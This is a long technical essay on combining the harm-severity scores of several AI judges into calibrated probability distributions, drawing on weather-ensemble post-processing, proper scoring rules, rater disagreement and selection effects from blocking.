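# Turning the Scores of Several AI Judges into a Calibrated Distribution of Harm Severity

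## Weather ensembles, AI judges and calibrated distributions

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score the work of another AI system. The score may measure quality or severity, which is how much harm an answer or action could do, on a stated scale such as 0 to 10. Different models give the same item different scores, and a single model often does too when it scores the item twice. A developer with scores of 4, 5 and 7 for one item knows something about it, but not how likely a careful human would be to rate it 8 or more.

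Meteorologists have faced a similar problem since the early 1990s. Their computer models produce several forecasts of the same quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature in Lyon, and they have developed ways to turn these forecasts into probabilities that are reliable when checked against measurements. Two of these methods, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) and quantile regression forests (QRF), require only a set of numbers for each case and a record of what then happened, so they could also be applied to judge scores. However, no physics governs how judges differ, and the record consists of human opinions instead of instrument readings.

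### How weather services correct their ensembles

A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and computes forward. Nobody can observe that state completely, and small initial errors grow during the forecast (Phipps, Lerch and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Ensemble Post-Processing for Wind Power Forecasts*). Weather centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has run ensembles operationally since the end of 1992, makes one control run from its best estimate and 50 more from perturbed versions of it (Jobst, 2024, *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*). The 50 perturbed members are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their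 labels makes no statistical difference.

The spread of an ensemble's members usually understates how uncertain the forecast is, a fault that forecasters call underdispersion. *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories* (2019) explains that the spread does not cover all the sources of uncertainty. Ensembles also share the systematic errors, or bias, of the model that produces them.

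If the observed temperature behaved like a sixth member of a five-member ensemble, it would be equally likely to fall in any of the six intervals created by the five forecasts. Four of those intervals lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, so the observation should fall within the ensemble's range two-thirds of the time. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues found that it did so 28.7% of the time for a University of Washington ensemble in the spring of 2000. Correcting each member's bias first raised the figure only to 31.1%.

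Statistical correction is older than ensembles. In 1972 Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined model output statistics (MOS) as a statistical relationship between the quantity to predict and the variables that a numerical model forecasts. NOAA's *What is MOS?* still quotes their definition. According to a history by Dallavalle (2020), a MOS forecast of the probability of rain had already replaced American forecasters' subjective forecast in January of that year. EMOS, which Gneiting and colleagues published in 2005, extended the regression to ensembles and used the members' spread to help set the width of the forecast. On the Washington temperatures, EMOS intervals meant to contain two thirds of the observations contained 68.6% of them.

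A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, adapted it to predict the whole distribution of outcomes instead of only the mean. Taillardat, Mestre and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts Using Quantile Regression Forests and Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, applied the method to the French weather service's 35-member ensemble. For temperature at Lyon, 36 hours ahead, the raw ensemble had an error score of 1.22 (lower is better), EMOS 0.80, and a forest that also used other weather variables 0.79. A forest using only temperature forecasts scored 0.83, slightly worse than EMOS, and the order was the same at Paris-Orly. At those two stations, at least, the forest's advantage seems to have come more from the extra variables than from the method.

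### From one judge to a panel

People use AI judges because human rating is slow and expensive, and *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) notes that the cost of human rating grows with every new model, prompt and use case. A judge needs only a prompt with a scoring rubric. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge rates the harm in a counsellor's replies from 1 to 5. Two experts read 100 of the dialogues and marked each as harmful or not. When scores of 2 and above counted as harmful, the judge agreed with the experts and their consensus in 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, though agreement beyond chance was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.33 to 0.39). *MHSafeEval* concludes that its rubric captures clinically meaningful distinctions in harm, but this comparison seems too weak to support that conclusion because the experts didn't rate severity.

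A panel is the set of judge scores for one item. The scores can come from different models, different prompts, or repeated samples of one model under one prompt. Repeated samples are exchangeable, like the perturbed runs of a weather model, but scores from different models are not, because one model may be known to score more harshly than the others.

Treating a panel of judges as an ensemble is convenient, but it hides a difference in where the spread comes from. A weather centre chooses its perturbations to represent uncertainty about the starting state, and the equations of the atmosphere determine how far the runs then drift apart. Differences between judges arise from training data, wording and random sampling, and nobody designed them to represent uncertainty. When three judges agree, the item may be clear, or all three may be making the same mistake.

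Averaging the panel's scores or counting its votes does not give a reliable probability of severe harm. Suppose that "severe" means a human label of 8 or more. The panel's scores of 4, 5 and 7 average 5.3, which is not a probability. The share of judges at 8 or above is zero, but that does not make severe harm impossible. The share is also coarse, since three judges can only produce 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The larger problem is that the share works as a probability only if the human rater behaves like one more judge on the panel. The same assumption failed in Washington, where the thermometer reading did not behave like one more forecast in the ensemble.

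In *FUSE* (2026), an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored fifty responses for harm without seeing the AI judge's scores. The judge ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts (a rank correlation of 0.63) but scored them 18.4 points higher on average, on a scale built from four sub-scores of up to 25 points each. Subtracting 18.4 from every score would not correct this, because the gap was smaller for responses the experts rated as more severe.

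A judge's average score can be nearly right while its estimate of how often responses reach a threshold is far off. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) shows this in a larger audit, of usefulness instead of harm. It compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings by people with experience in the relevant occupation. These workers rated 61.1% of the AI responses acceptable, meaning 7 or more on a nine-point scale, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses only 0.12 points too high on average but overstated the acceptable share by 17.3 percentage points, because its scores bunched near the threshold.

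*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that using more judges does not guarantee reliability and may add variability. Adding judges also does not average out the errors they share.

### Calibration, sharpness and score adjustment

The developer needs a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every possible severity of one item, given its panel scores. For the panel scores of 4, 5 and 7, it might put 15% on severities up to 3, 50% on 4 to 6, 20% on 7 and 15% on 8 or more. These numbers are invented; EMOS or a forest would produce real ones. The probability of severe harm, meaning a severity of 8 or more, is the last figure, 15%.

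A single item can't show whether a predicted 15% chance of severe harm was right. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the items given a 15% chance of severe harm, about 15% should turn out severe when people label them. Calibration depends on both the predictions and the outcomes, while sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are, depends only on the predictions.

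A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being sharp. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation. Each round draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and the climatological forecaster's 90.7%. Both are calibrated, but the ideal forecaster is sharper, with intervals 3.29 units wide compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster.

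Suppose a developer ignored the panel of judges and gave every item the distribution of past labels. If 6% of past items were severe, each new item would get a 6% probability of being severe. That would be correct on average, but it wouldn't help decide which item a human should look at first. This is why Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery set forecasters the aim of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means making the distributions as narrow as possible while the probabilities still match the frequencies.

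The 2005 results for sea-level air pressure show how forecasts can miss that aim. All the intervals have a nominal coverage of 66.7%.

| Forecast | Observations inside the interval | Average width (millibars) |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 67.0% | 11.83 |
| Raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 |
| Ensemble after bias correction | 40.7% | 2.77 |
| EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 |

Bias correction made the coverage worse here. It pulls every member towards the observations, so the members also move closer together, and the range shrinks faster than the errors do.

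This matters for judges because much of the work on them does only the equivalent of bias correction and calls it calibration. Subasic and colleagues use "calibration" to mean any mapping from judge scores to human scores that a developer fits on a small labelled set. Their method matches quantiles. If 80% of the judge's scores are 7 or lower and 80% of the human scores are 5 or lower, a 7 becomes a 5. "Score adjustment" is a better name for such a mapping, and it reserves "calibration" for probabilities.

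Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods of score adjustment, and 14 brought a statistically significant improvement over the raw judge. The median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494, however, because a mapping that never reverses the order of two scores cannot improve the order. An adjusted score is also still one number, with no estimate of its error. Subasic and colleagues describe a variant that passes a judge's whole distribution of possible scores through the mapping, but the width of the result still comes from the judge's own uncertainty, and no step in the fit compares that width with the judge's actual errors.

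### Scoring a whole distribution

Comparing two sets of predictive distributions requires a proper scoring rule, a penalty that forecasters cannot expect to reduce by issuing a distribution they don't believe. If outcomes follow a distribution G, issuing G gives the lowest expected penalty. The rule is strictly proper if no other distribution gives an expected penalty as low.

The requirement is easy to violate. Suppose the true probability of severe harm is 0.3, the forecaster states p, and the penalty is the absolute distance between p and the outcome (1 for severe, 0 for not). The expected penalty is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting no risk. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which avoids this problem because its expected value, 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², is smallest at p = 0.3.

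Severity has many possible thresholds, not one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over all of them:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}\bigr)^2\,dt$$

Here F(t) is the predicted probability that severity is at most t, y is the label, and the indicator is 1 when the label is at most t and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the result is in points of the severity scale. For a raw panel of M scores, which puts probability 1/M on each, Phipps and colleagues give an equivalent sum:

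$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

Take the panel of 4, 5 and 7 again, and suppose that the human label turns out to be 8.

1. The distances to the label are 4, 3 and 1, with a mean of 2.67.
2. The distances between the judges are 1 (4 and 5), 3 (4 and 7) and 2 (5 and 7), which add up to 6. The double sum counts each pair twice and so comes to 12. Dividing by 2 × 3² = 18 gives 0.67.
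3. The CRPS is 2.67 − 0.67 = 2.00.

The integral gives the same value. F is 1/3 between 4 and 5, 2/3 between 5 and 7, and 1 from 7 on, while the indicator is 0 until 8, so the area is 1/9 + 2 × 4/9 + 1 = 2.

If all three judges had given 5⅓, the same average, the second term would vanish and the CRPS would be 2.67, the ordinary absolute error. The wider panel did better because its spread allowed for error. Spread improves the CRPS only when the average misses the label. If the label had been 5⅓ (the mean of several raters, say), the unanimous panel would have had a CRPS of 0 and the wider one 0.44.

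The choice of CRPS formula matters for small panels. Taillardat and colleagues use a "fair" version that divides the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². With three judges and the same scores and label, the double-sum term becomes 12/12 = 1 and the CRPS becomes 1.67. CRPS values computed with different versions are not comparable.

The logarithmic score, which penalises a low predicted density at the outcome, is also proper, but it penalises large misses much more heavily than the CRPS does. For the Washington temperatures, the raw ensemble had a logarithmic score of 21.45 and a CRPS of 2.07, while EMOS had 2.49 and 1.61. Gneiting and colleagues preferred the CRPS because a few outliers can dominate the logarithmic score. Human severity labels will presumably contain some outliers.

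A good CRPS requires both calibration and sharpness, but labels alone can supply only calibration. In the audit of workplace tasks, Lyu and Thompson report that judge scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings, even after score adjustment. If severity behaved the same way, a distribution built on such a score would have a standard deviation only about 4% smaller than one that ignored the judge (√0.915 ≈ 0.957). This estimate may be too pessimistic, because harm may be easier to recognise than good office work. Also, only one worker rated each response, so part of the unexplained variance is disagreement among people, which no judge could predict. The method therefore depends on whether human labels can make the probabilities right on average and whether the judges' scores contain enough information about harm to make the distributions narrow.

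## Choosing the harm outcome to predict

The developer must choose the outcome before fitting anything, because the same predictions can be well calibrated for one outcome and badly calibrated for another. Suppose the predicted chance of severe harm, meaning a rating of 8 or higher, is 15% for each item in a set. That may be about right if the outcome is one reviewer's rating. If the outcome is the average of a hundred raters, the same items might almost never reach 8, because an average rarely comes out that high when people disagree.

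Harm is harder to measure than temperature. A thermometer may be off by a fraction of a degree, but that is small beside the error of most forecasts, and a second thermometer next to it would show nearly the same temperature. Two people rating the harm of the same answer can differ by half the scale. A thermometer also records the temperature whatever the forecast was, whereas an answer that the developer blocks never does any damage that someone could record.

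### Four possible targets

The cheapest target is the rating of one randomly drawn person. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) paid raters $22.50 each to judge about 50 AI-generated images, or about 45 cents per rating. A single rating suits decisions that depend on how one person will react, such as whether the next user will report an answer or whether the reviewer on duty will uphold a block.

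The mean rating from a whole pool of raters costs more to collect. Rastogi and colleagues gathered about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 images, at roughly $14 an image. The same money would have bought single ratings of about 32,000 images. A pool mean suits comparisons between two versions of a model, or a rule that has to serve a whole user base. But it can hide a minority's view, because an answer that four-fifths of people find harmless and one-fifth find appalling has a moderate mean.

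Expert verdicts are useful for enforcing a written policy and for judging harms that most people can't recognise, such as a workable step in making a toxin. They are slow to collect, and *FUSE* has them for only fifty responses. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had one trust-and-safety expert label each chatbot conversation and a pool of five others verify the label.

Developers, insurers and regulators presumably care ultimately about realised damage, but it is the hardest target to use. It occurs late if at all, is hard to trace to one answer, and is nearly always zero because people never act on most of the dangerous instructions they receive. It is better suited to pricing insurance, or to checking whether severity ratings match actual damage, than to deciding how to handle a single answer.

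| Target | Main cost | Decisions it serves |
|---|---|---|
| One random person's rating | One label per item | Predicting a complaint or a single reviewer's ruling |
| Mean of a rater pool | Many labels per item | Comparing models, setting general rules |
| Expert verdict | Scarce specialist time | Enforcing a policy, judging technical dangers |
| Realised damage | Long delays, missing records | Insurance, checking the other three targets |

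### What the variance of a label consists of

These targets need distributions of different widths. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gives a formula that shows why. Suppose that rater *a* has a settled opinion μₐ of an item, the score that the rater would reach given unlimited care. An actual rating adds some noise to that opinion, with variance σₐ². The pool's mean opinion is m, and the settled opinions vary around it with variance τ². Given the data so far, D, the variance of one new rating y is then

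$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid D)=\bar\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}[\tau^2\mid D]+\mathrm{Var}(m\mid D)$$

where σ̄² is the average noise within a rater. The second term is real disagreement between raters, and the last is ignorance of where the pool's mean lies. More labels reduce only the ignorance. They will not make people agree or make a tired rater more consistent.

Take an invented item that five people rate 2, 3, 3, 7 and 8.

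1. The mean is 23/5 = 4.6.
2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 29.2. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 7.3, which estimates the noise and the disagreement together.
3. The mean of five ratings has a variance of 7.3/5 = 1.46. This is the remaining ignorance about the pool's mean.
4. A sixth person's rating has all three components, so its variance is 7.3 + 1.46 = 8.76.

The table gives the resulting predictions under a normal curve, which is a crude choice here because there are only five ratings and they form two clusters.

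| Quantity to predict | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more person's rating | 2.96 | 0.8 to 8.4 | 13% |
| Mean of five more people | 1.71 | 2.4 to 6.8 | 2.3% |
| Mean of the whole pool | 1.21 | 3.1 to 6.1 | 0.2% |

A distribution calibrated to single raters is therefore about 2.4 times too wide for the pool mean. If a developer checked such distributions against pool means for many items like this one, the 80% intervals would contain the pool mean 99.8% of the time. The opposite mistake is worse, because 80% intervals built for the pool mean would contain a single person's rating only 40% of the time. The middle row matters in practice because a "pool mean" in a real dataset is usually the mean of three or five people, so it still has sampling error. A developer who averages three ratings for some items and ten for others is mixing two prediction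 targets in one dataset.

Separating noise within a rater from disagreement between raters requires repeated ratings by the same person. Suppose the five people rate the item again a month later, and the squared difference between each person's two scores averages 2. Each rating contributes half of that, so the noise variance is 1 and the other 6.3 is disagreement. Lail points out that forecasting doesn't need this separation, since the prediction uses only their sum. It would help in deciding how to improve the ratings, because a clearer rubric or shorter shifts might reduce the noise but wouldn't remove a sincere difference of opinion.

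### How far people agree about harm

The two counselling experts in *MHSafeEval* agreed with each other on roughly 72% to 81% of the 86 dialogues that both rated, as estimated from the published precision and recall. Those figures imply that one expert marked 82 of 91 dialogues as harmful and the other 67 of 90, and that both marked 62 of the 86 shared dialogues as harmful. The judge agreed with each expert at least about as often as the experts agreed with each other, so its modest score may reflect the quality of the labels as much as that of the judge.

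The experts agreed least about counsellors who passively go along with something harmful, for example by leaving a client's false belief uncorrected. Severity is even harder to judge. *MHSafeEval* includes two nearly identical exchanges in which a client prefers herbal supplements to antidepressants and the counsellor replies that some people do. On a scale of 1 to 5, it presents one as an example of severity 4 and the other as an example of severity 2. In the more severe example a doctor has prescribed the antidepressants, and in the milder one the counsellor asks a follow-up question. Those details may justify a two-point difference, but a careful rater could easily disagree.

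Larger datasets show the disagreement more directly. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and excluded 19 of them for poor work. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%.

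The experts' share of unsafe conversations was thus 26 percentage points higher than the crowd's. Probabilities calibrated to the crowd's majority would be far too low for a team that enforces the experts' policy, and improving the judges would not close the gap. The crowd was more lenient even though a single "yes" to any of 16 questions made a rater's verdict unsafe.

Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 people, in equal-sized groups by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate images. On a five-point harm scale, the raters' reliability was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Who was in the pool also changed the result. Out of 450 bias-related images, simulated five-person panels of only South Asian, only Latino or only Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed as safe. Raters trained in safety policy missed many bias-related harms that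 the diverse pool caught. People also gave higher scores when asked how harmful others would find an image than when asked about themselves. A target such as "the pool mean" therefore has to specify the pool and the question.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale, asking 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 user prompts from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harm. Part of this pattern arises because ratings that average close to 0 have little room to vary. Even so, a distribution of constant width would fit badly, and single ratings are least dependable in a range where a developer may have to decide whether to block.

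Aroyo and colleagues write that telling real disagreement from carelessness needs more work. Neither their data nor those of Li and colleagues can separate the two directly, because no one rated the same item twice, but Li and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence. When they showed GPT-5 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its average error in predicting that person's ratings of other prompts was 19.5 points out of 100, compared with 25.6 when they showed it the pool's mean ratings instead. A person's earlier ratings would help little if the disagreement were pure noise, so a good part of it must be stable, though this could include a habit of scoring everything high. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. A developer whose items always go to the same few reviewers might do well to predict each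 reviewer's ratings separately.

All three datasets probably overstate how much people disagree about ordinary outputs. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed, Li and colleagues filled their dataset with borderline prompts, and the users in the chatbot conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot. But developers most need a probability for borderline items.

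### When one rater could defend several scores

A single rater may also find more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when the item lacks context or the rubric leaves a term such as "toxic" vague. Most labelling tasks still force the rater to choose one option, which discards information.

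When half the raters call a comment toxic, half may be sure that it is and half sure that it isn't, or all of them may find both answers defensible and pick one at random. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic should see 50% support for removal in the first case and 100% in the second, yet the recorded labels are the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the sets of answers raters find acceptable only if raters have instructions for what to do when several answers fit.

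Guerdan and colleagues then tested how much this matters for choosing a judge, using 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. For each task, they compared the judge that scored best on a standard agreement measure with the judge that would have performed best in use, for instance at filtering content. The judges picked by the standard measures performed up to 30% worse, or 31% in the conference version of the paper, which covers nine models. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small performed best but ranked second to last when judges were scored against forced choices. Because the datasets held only forced choices from humans, the researchers had to simulate how often a rater who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, so these figures depend on the rate they assumed. The losses grew as that rate rose.

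The simplest remedy is a tie-breaking rule in the rubric, such as "if several severities seem defensible, give the highest". The rule changes what is being predicted, so the developer should choose one that fits the decision. Another remedy is to ask raters for every score they would accept, such as "3 to 7" instead of 5. This takes more effort per item, but in the experiments about 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to correct the rest almost as well as having both for every item. The framework covers scales with separate steps, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10, but not continuous sliders.

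### Which items deserve more labels

Extra labels reduce ignorance but not disagreement, so a developer would like to send raters the items the judge lacks information about and skip those on which people disagree. For example, the developer would learn little from a sixth rating of the item rated 2, 3, 3, 7 and 8. Lail tested whether the two kinds of item can be distinguished.

The method treats the judge's prediction as a handful of human labels. For example, a judge might predict a 50% chance of mild harm, 30% of moderate and 20% of severe. If the prediction has the weight of five labels, it counts as 2.5 mild, 1.5 moderate and 1 severe. Two people then rate the item severe, which makes the counts 2.5, 1.5 and 3, or 36%, 21% and 43%. These percentages reflect how raters are expected to disagree, and the total count, now seven, shows how much evidence supports them. A regression on labelled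 items sets the judge's weight, using features such as how closely an item resembles those already labelled.

To check this against a known truth, Lail invented 500 weighted three-sided dice. Each die's bias stood in for the opinions of a rater pool, and up to ten rolls stood in for labels. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to nearly complete. At least for dice, the method separated ignorance from disagreement as intended. Its estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true disagreement, meaning how evenly the die's probability was spread across its sides. Its estimate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the true disagreement and −0.12 with the error.

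The judge tended to state higher confidence when its errors were larger (a correlation of 0.22 across all the dice). Its confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, but only 14.8 when it had a nearly complete description, which made its predictions almost exact.

The second experiment used labels from real people. In the ChaosNLI collection of sentence pairs, 100 annotators per pair each decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail took 3,113 pairs, revealed between zero and ten labels for each, and held back half of all the labels for the evaluation. Lail then tested several rules for choosing which tenth of the pairs (311) would receive more labels. The table shows how much each rule's labels reduced the total error. The error for one pair is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual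 shares of the three answers.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Largest expected gain from one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as ranking by ignorance (a difference of 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1). Lail's planned main test, which compared the expected gain from one more label with total uncertainty, was inconclusive.

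The tie arose because the judge was about equally familiar with all the sentence pairs. The regression therefore gave nearly every prediction the same weight, equal to about five labels, and the ranking depended only on label counts. Harm data may differ, since a judge could be much more familiar with insults than with pathogens. Lail knows of no public dataset that could test this. Until one exists, a developer can start with the counting rule, which requires no model, and should not send items to raters merely because the judge's prediction seems split between outcomes.

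### Outcomes that blocking hides

A high severity score often leads the system to block the output or action, so no damage follows. The record of realised damage therefore covers only what the system let through, which is mostly what the judges considered safe.

The distortion can be large. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 would cause severe harm, and blocks 500. The blocked outputs include 150 of the severe ones, so the other 50 are among the 9,500 that go through. The damage record shows a rate of 50 in 9,500, or about 0.5%, when the true rate is 2%. Worse, the record has no outcomes for the highest panel scores, so a model fitted to it would have to extrapolate there.

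Human ratings avoid much of this problem because people can read a blocked answer and rate how harmful it would have been. That is a strong practical reason to prefer one of the rating targets. However, the ratings only solve the problem if raters receive the blocked outputs and some of the allowed ones. Many teams will be tempted to label only the outputs that drew a complaint or a high score, but doing so produces another selected sample.

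The standard remedy is to label a random share of everything and to record the probability with which each item entered the sample. The shares can differ between groups as long as none is zero. Each label then counts as one divided by its probability. With 10% of the blocked outputs and 2% of the allowed ones, the invented example would look like this on average:

| Group | Outputs | Labels | Severe labels | Weight | Estimated severe outputs |
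|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 500 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 150 |
| Allowed | 9,500 | 190 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The weighted total of 200 is correct on average, but a single severe label among the allowed outputs accounts for a quarter of it. More than a third of such samples would contain no severe allowed output, and the estimate would then be about 150. Because severe labels are rare, most of the rating budget may have to go to allowed outputs, with higher sampling rates for those that scored just below the blocking threshold.

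Weighting cannot recover the damage that blocked outputs would have caused, because no blocked output in the sample has an observed outcome. For an AI agent's actions, a developer could run a random share of the blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system and record the damage. Releasing a few blocked outputs at random would also supply the missing outcomes, but this is acceptable only where the worst possible harm is mild.

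Labels collected under a rule such as fewest-labels-first are also a selected sample. They can help fit the model, but a fair check of its calibration needs either a separate random sample or weights that account for the selection rule.

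## Choosing the judges and counting their independent opinions

After choosing the outcome to predict, the developer has to decide which scores to predict it from. Ten scores may hold little more information than one. If they all come from one model, averaging them reduces its random variation but not its consistent mistakes. Ten different models may still make the same mistakes on the same items.

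### Four sources of scores

| Source | What varies between scores | Exchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one model | Random choices while the model writes its answer | Yes |
| Token probabilities of one model | The same randomness, read directly instead of sampled | Gives a whole distribution, not separate members |
| Reworded prompts | The model's sensitivity to wording | Only if drawn at random for each item |
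| Different models | Training data, training methods, strictness | No |

Exchangeable members should share one weight. Repeated samples are exchangeable because the third sample for one item has no connection with the third sample for the next, so a regression that gave third samples extra weight would be fitting noise. Models differ in lasting ways, so each can have its own weight. Wordings are exchangeable if the developer draws three at random from a large pool for each item. But if every item gets the same three wordings, one of them may always produce harsher scores and should have its own weight.

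Many panels will mix these sources, for example by taking five samples from each of three models. The simplest approach is to average each model's samples first and then weight the models. A plain average over all the scores would weight each model by its number of samples, so if one model were sampled ten times and another once, the first would get 10/11 of the weight.

### Reading a score from token probabilities

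Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every possible token. When the next token is the score, these probabilities show how often each score would come up in repeated sampling. For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of all tokens that mean yes by the total for yes and no. The same method works for scores. If a judge puts 0.45 on a severity of 6, 0.30 on 7, 0.15 on 8 and the remaining 0.10 on tokens that aren't scores, dividing each score's probability by their total of 0.90 gives 50%, 33% and 17%. The most likely score is 6, but the mean is 6.7. One commercial interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a scale of 0 to 10 but not for 0 to 100.

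The mean of a judge's score distribution is usually a better summary than the most likely score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean picked the human-preferred answer more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons.

The method works poorly when a judge reasons in writing before it gives a score. In the same experiments, asking GPT-4o for a brief explanation before the score cut the standard deviation of its score distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. The written reasoning mostly determines the score that follows. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found token probabilities uninformative for this reason in judges that had to fill in a reasoning field before the verdict. For such a judge, the developer should sample the whole answer several times, so that the reasoning varies too.

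Token probabilities are also overconfident. In 490 comparisons between two answers, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for probabilities the judge stated in words. Both can be inputs to a statistical model, but neither is a predictive distribution of human labels.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) pools the judges' distributions with a weighted geometric mean, which favors scores the judges agree on but lets one judge nearly rule out a score by giving it almost no probability. This seems dangerous when estimating the chance of severe harm. If three judges put 20%, 20% and 0.01% on a severity of 8 or more, their ordinary average is 13%, but their equally weighted geometric mean is 1.6% before rescaling.

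### Variation within a judge and between judges

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark of models for public administration, measured variation within one judge and between judges on a scale of 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini scored 200 outputs per task ten times each. Its scores varied even with the random seed fixed and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, set to zero. For the comparison between judges, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored the same 200 outputs for each measure.

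| Measure | Standard deviation within one judge | Standard deviation between three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.043 | 0.100 |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant material | 0.054 | 0.221 |

The between-judge variance is roughly 5 to 17 times the within-judge variance, so repeated samples of one judge would have missed most of the variation in this panel. Dalerci and colleagues describe the between-judge variance as two to four times larger, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations.

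The judges differed partly in strictness. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the outputs because it rejected answers whose causal link the source didn't state outright. Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Score adjustment can remove a constant difference in strictness, but the judges also ranked the outputs differently, with average rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.68.

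In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied repeated samples more closely. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times and scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons went against its own majority verdict. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 pairs (Cohen's kappa = 0.51).

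Repeated scoring of the same answer accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the scores. This share was high because Yagubyan chose answers that were all good, with averages of about 9.3 and 9.4, so they differed little in quality. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.60 points, and would make up only about 5% of the variance among items whose true severities had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The noise might be larger in the middle of the scale, since a score near 10 has little room to rise.

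### The effective number of judges

Suppose that each of k judges makes an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

$$\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)\varphi]}{k}$$

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

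$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391:

1. (9 − 1) × 0.391 = 3.128.
2. Adding 1 gives 4.128.
3. 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

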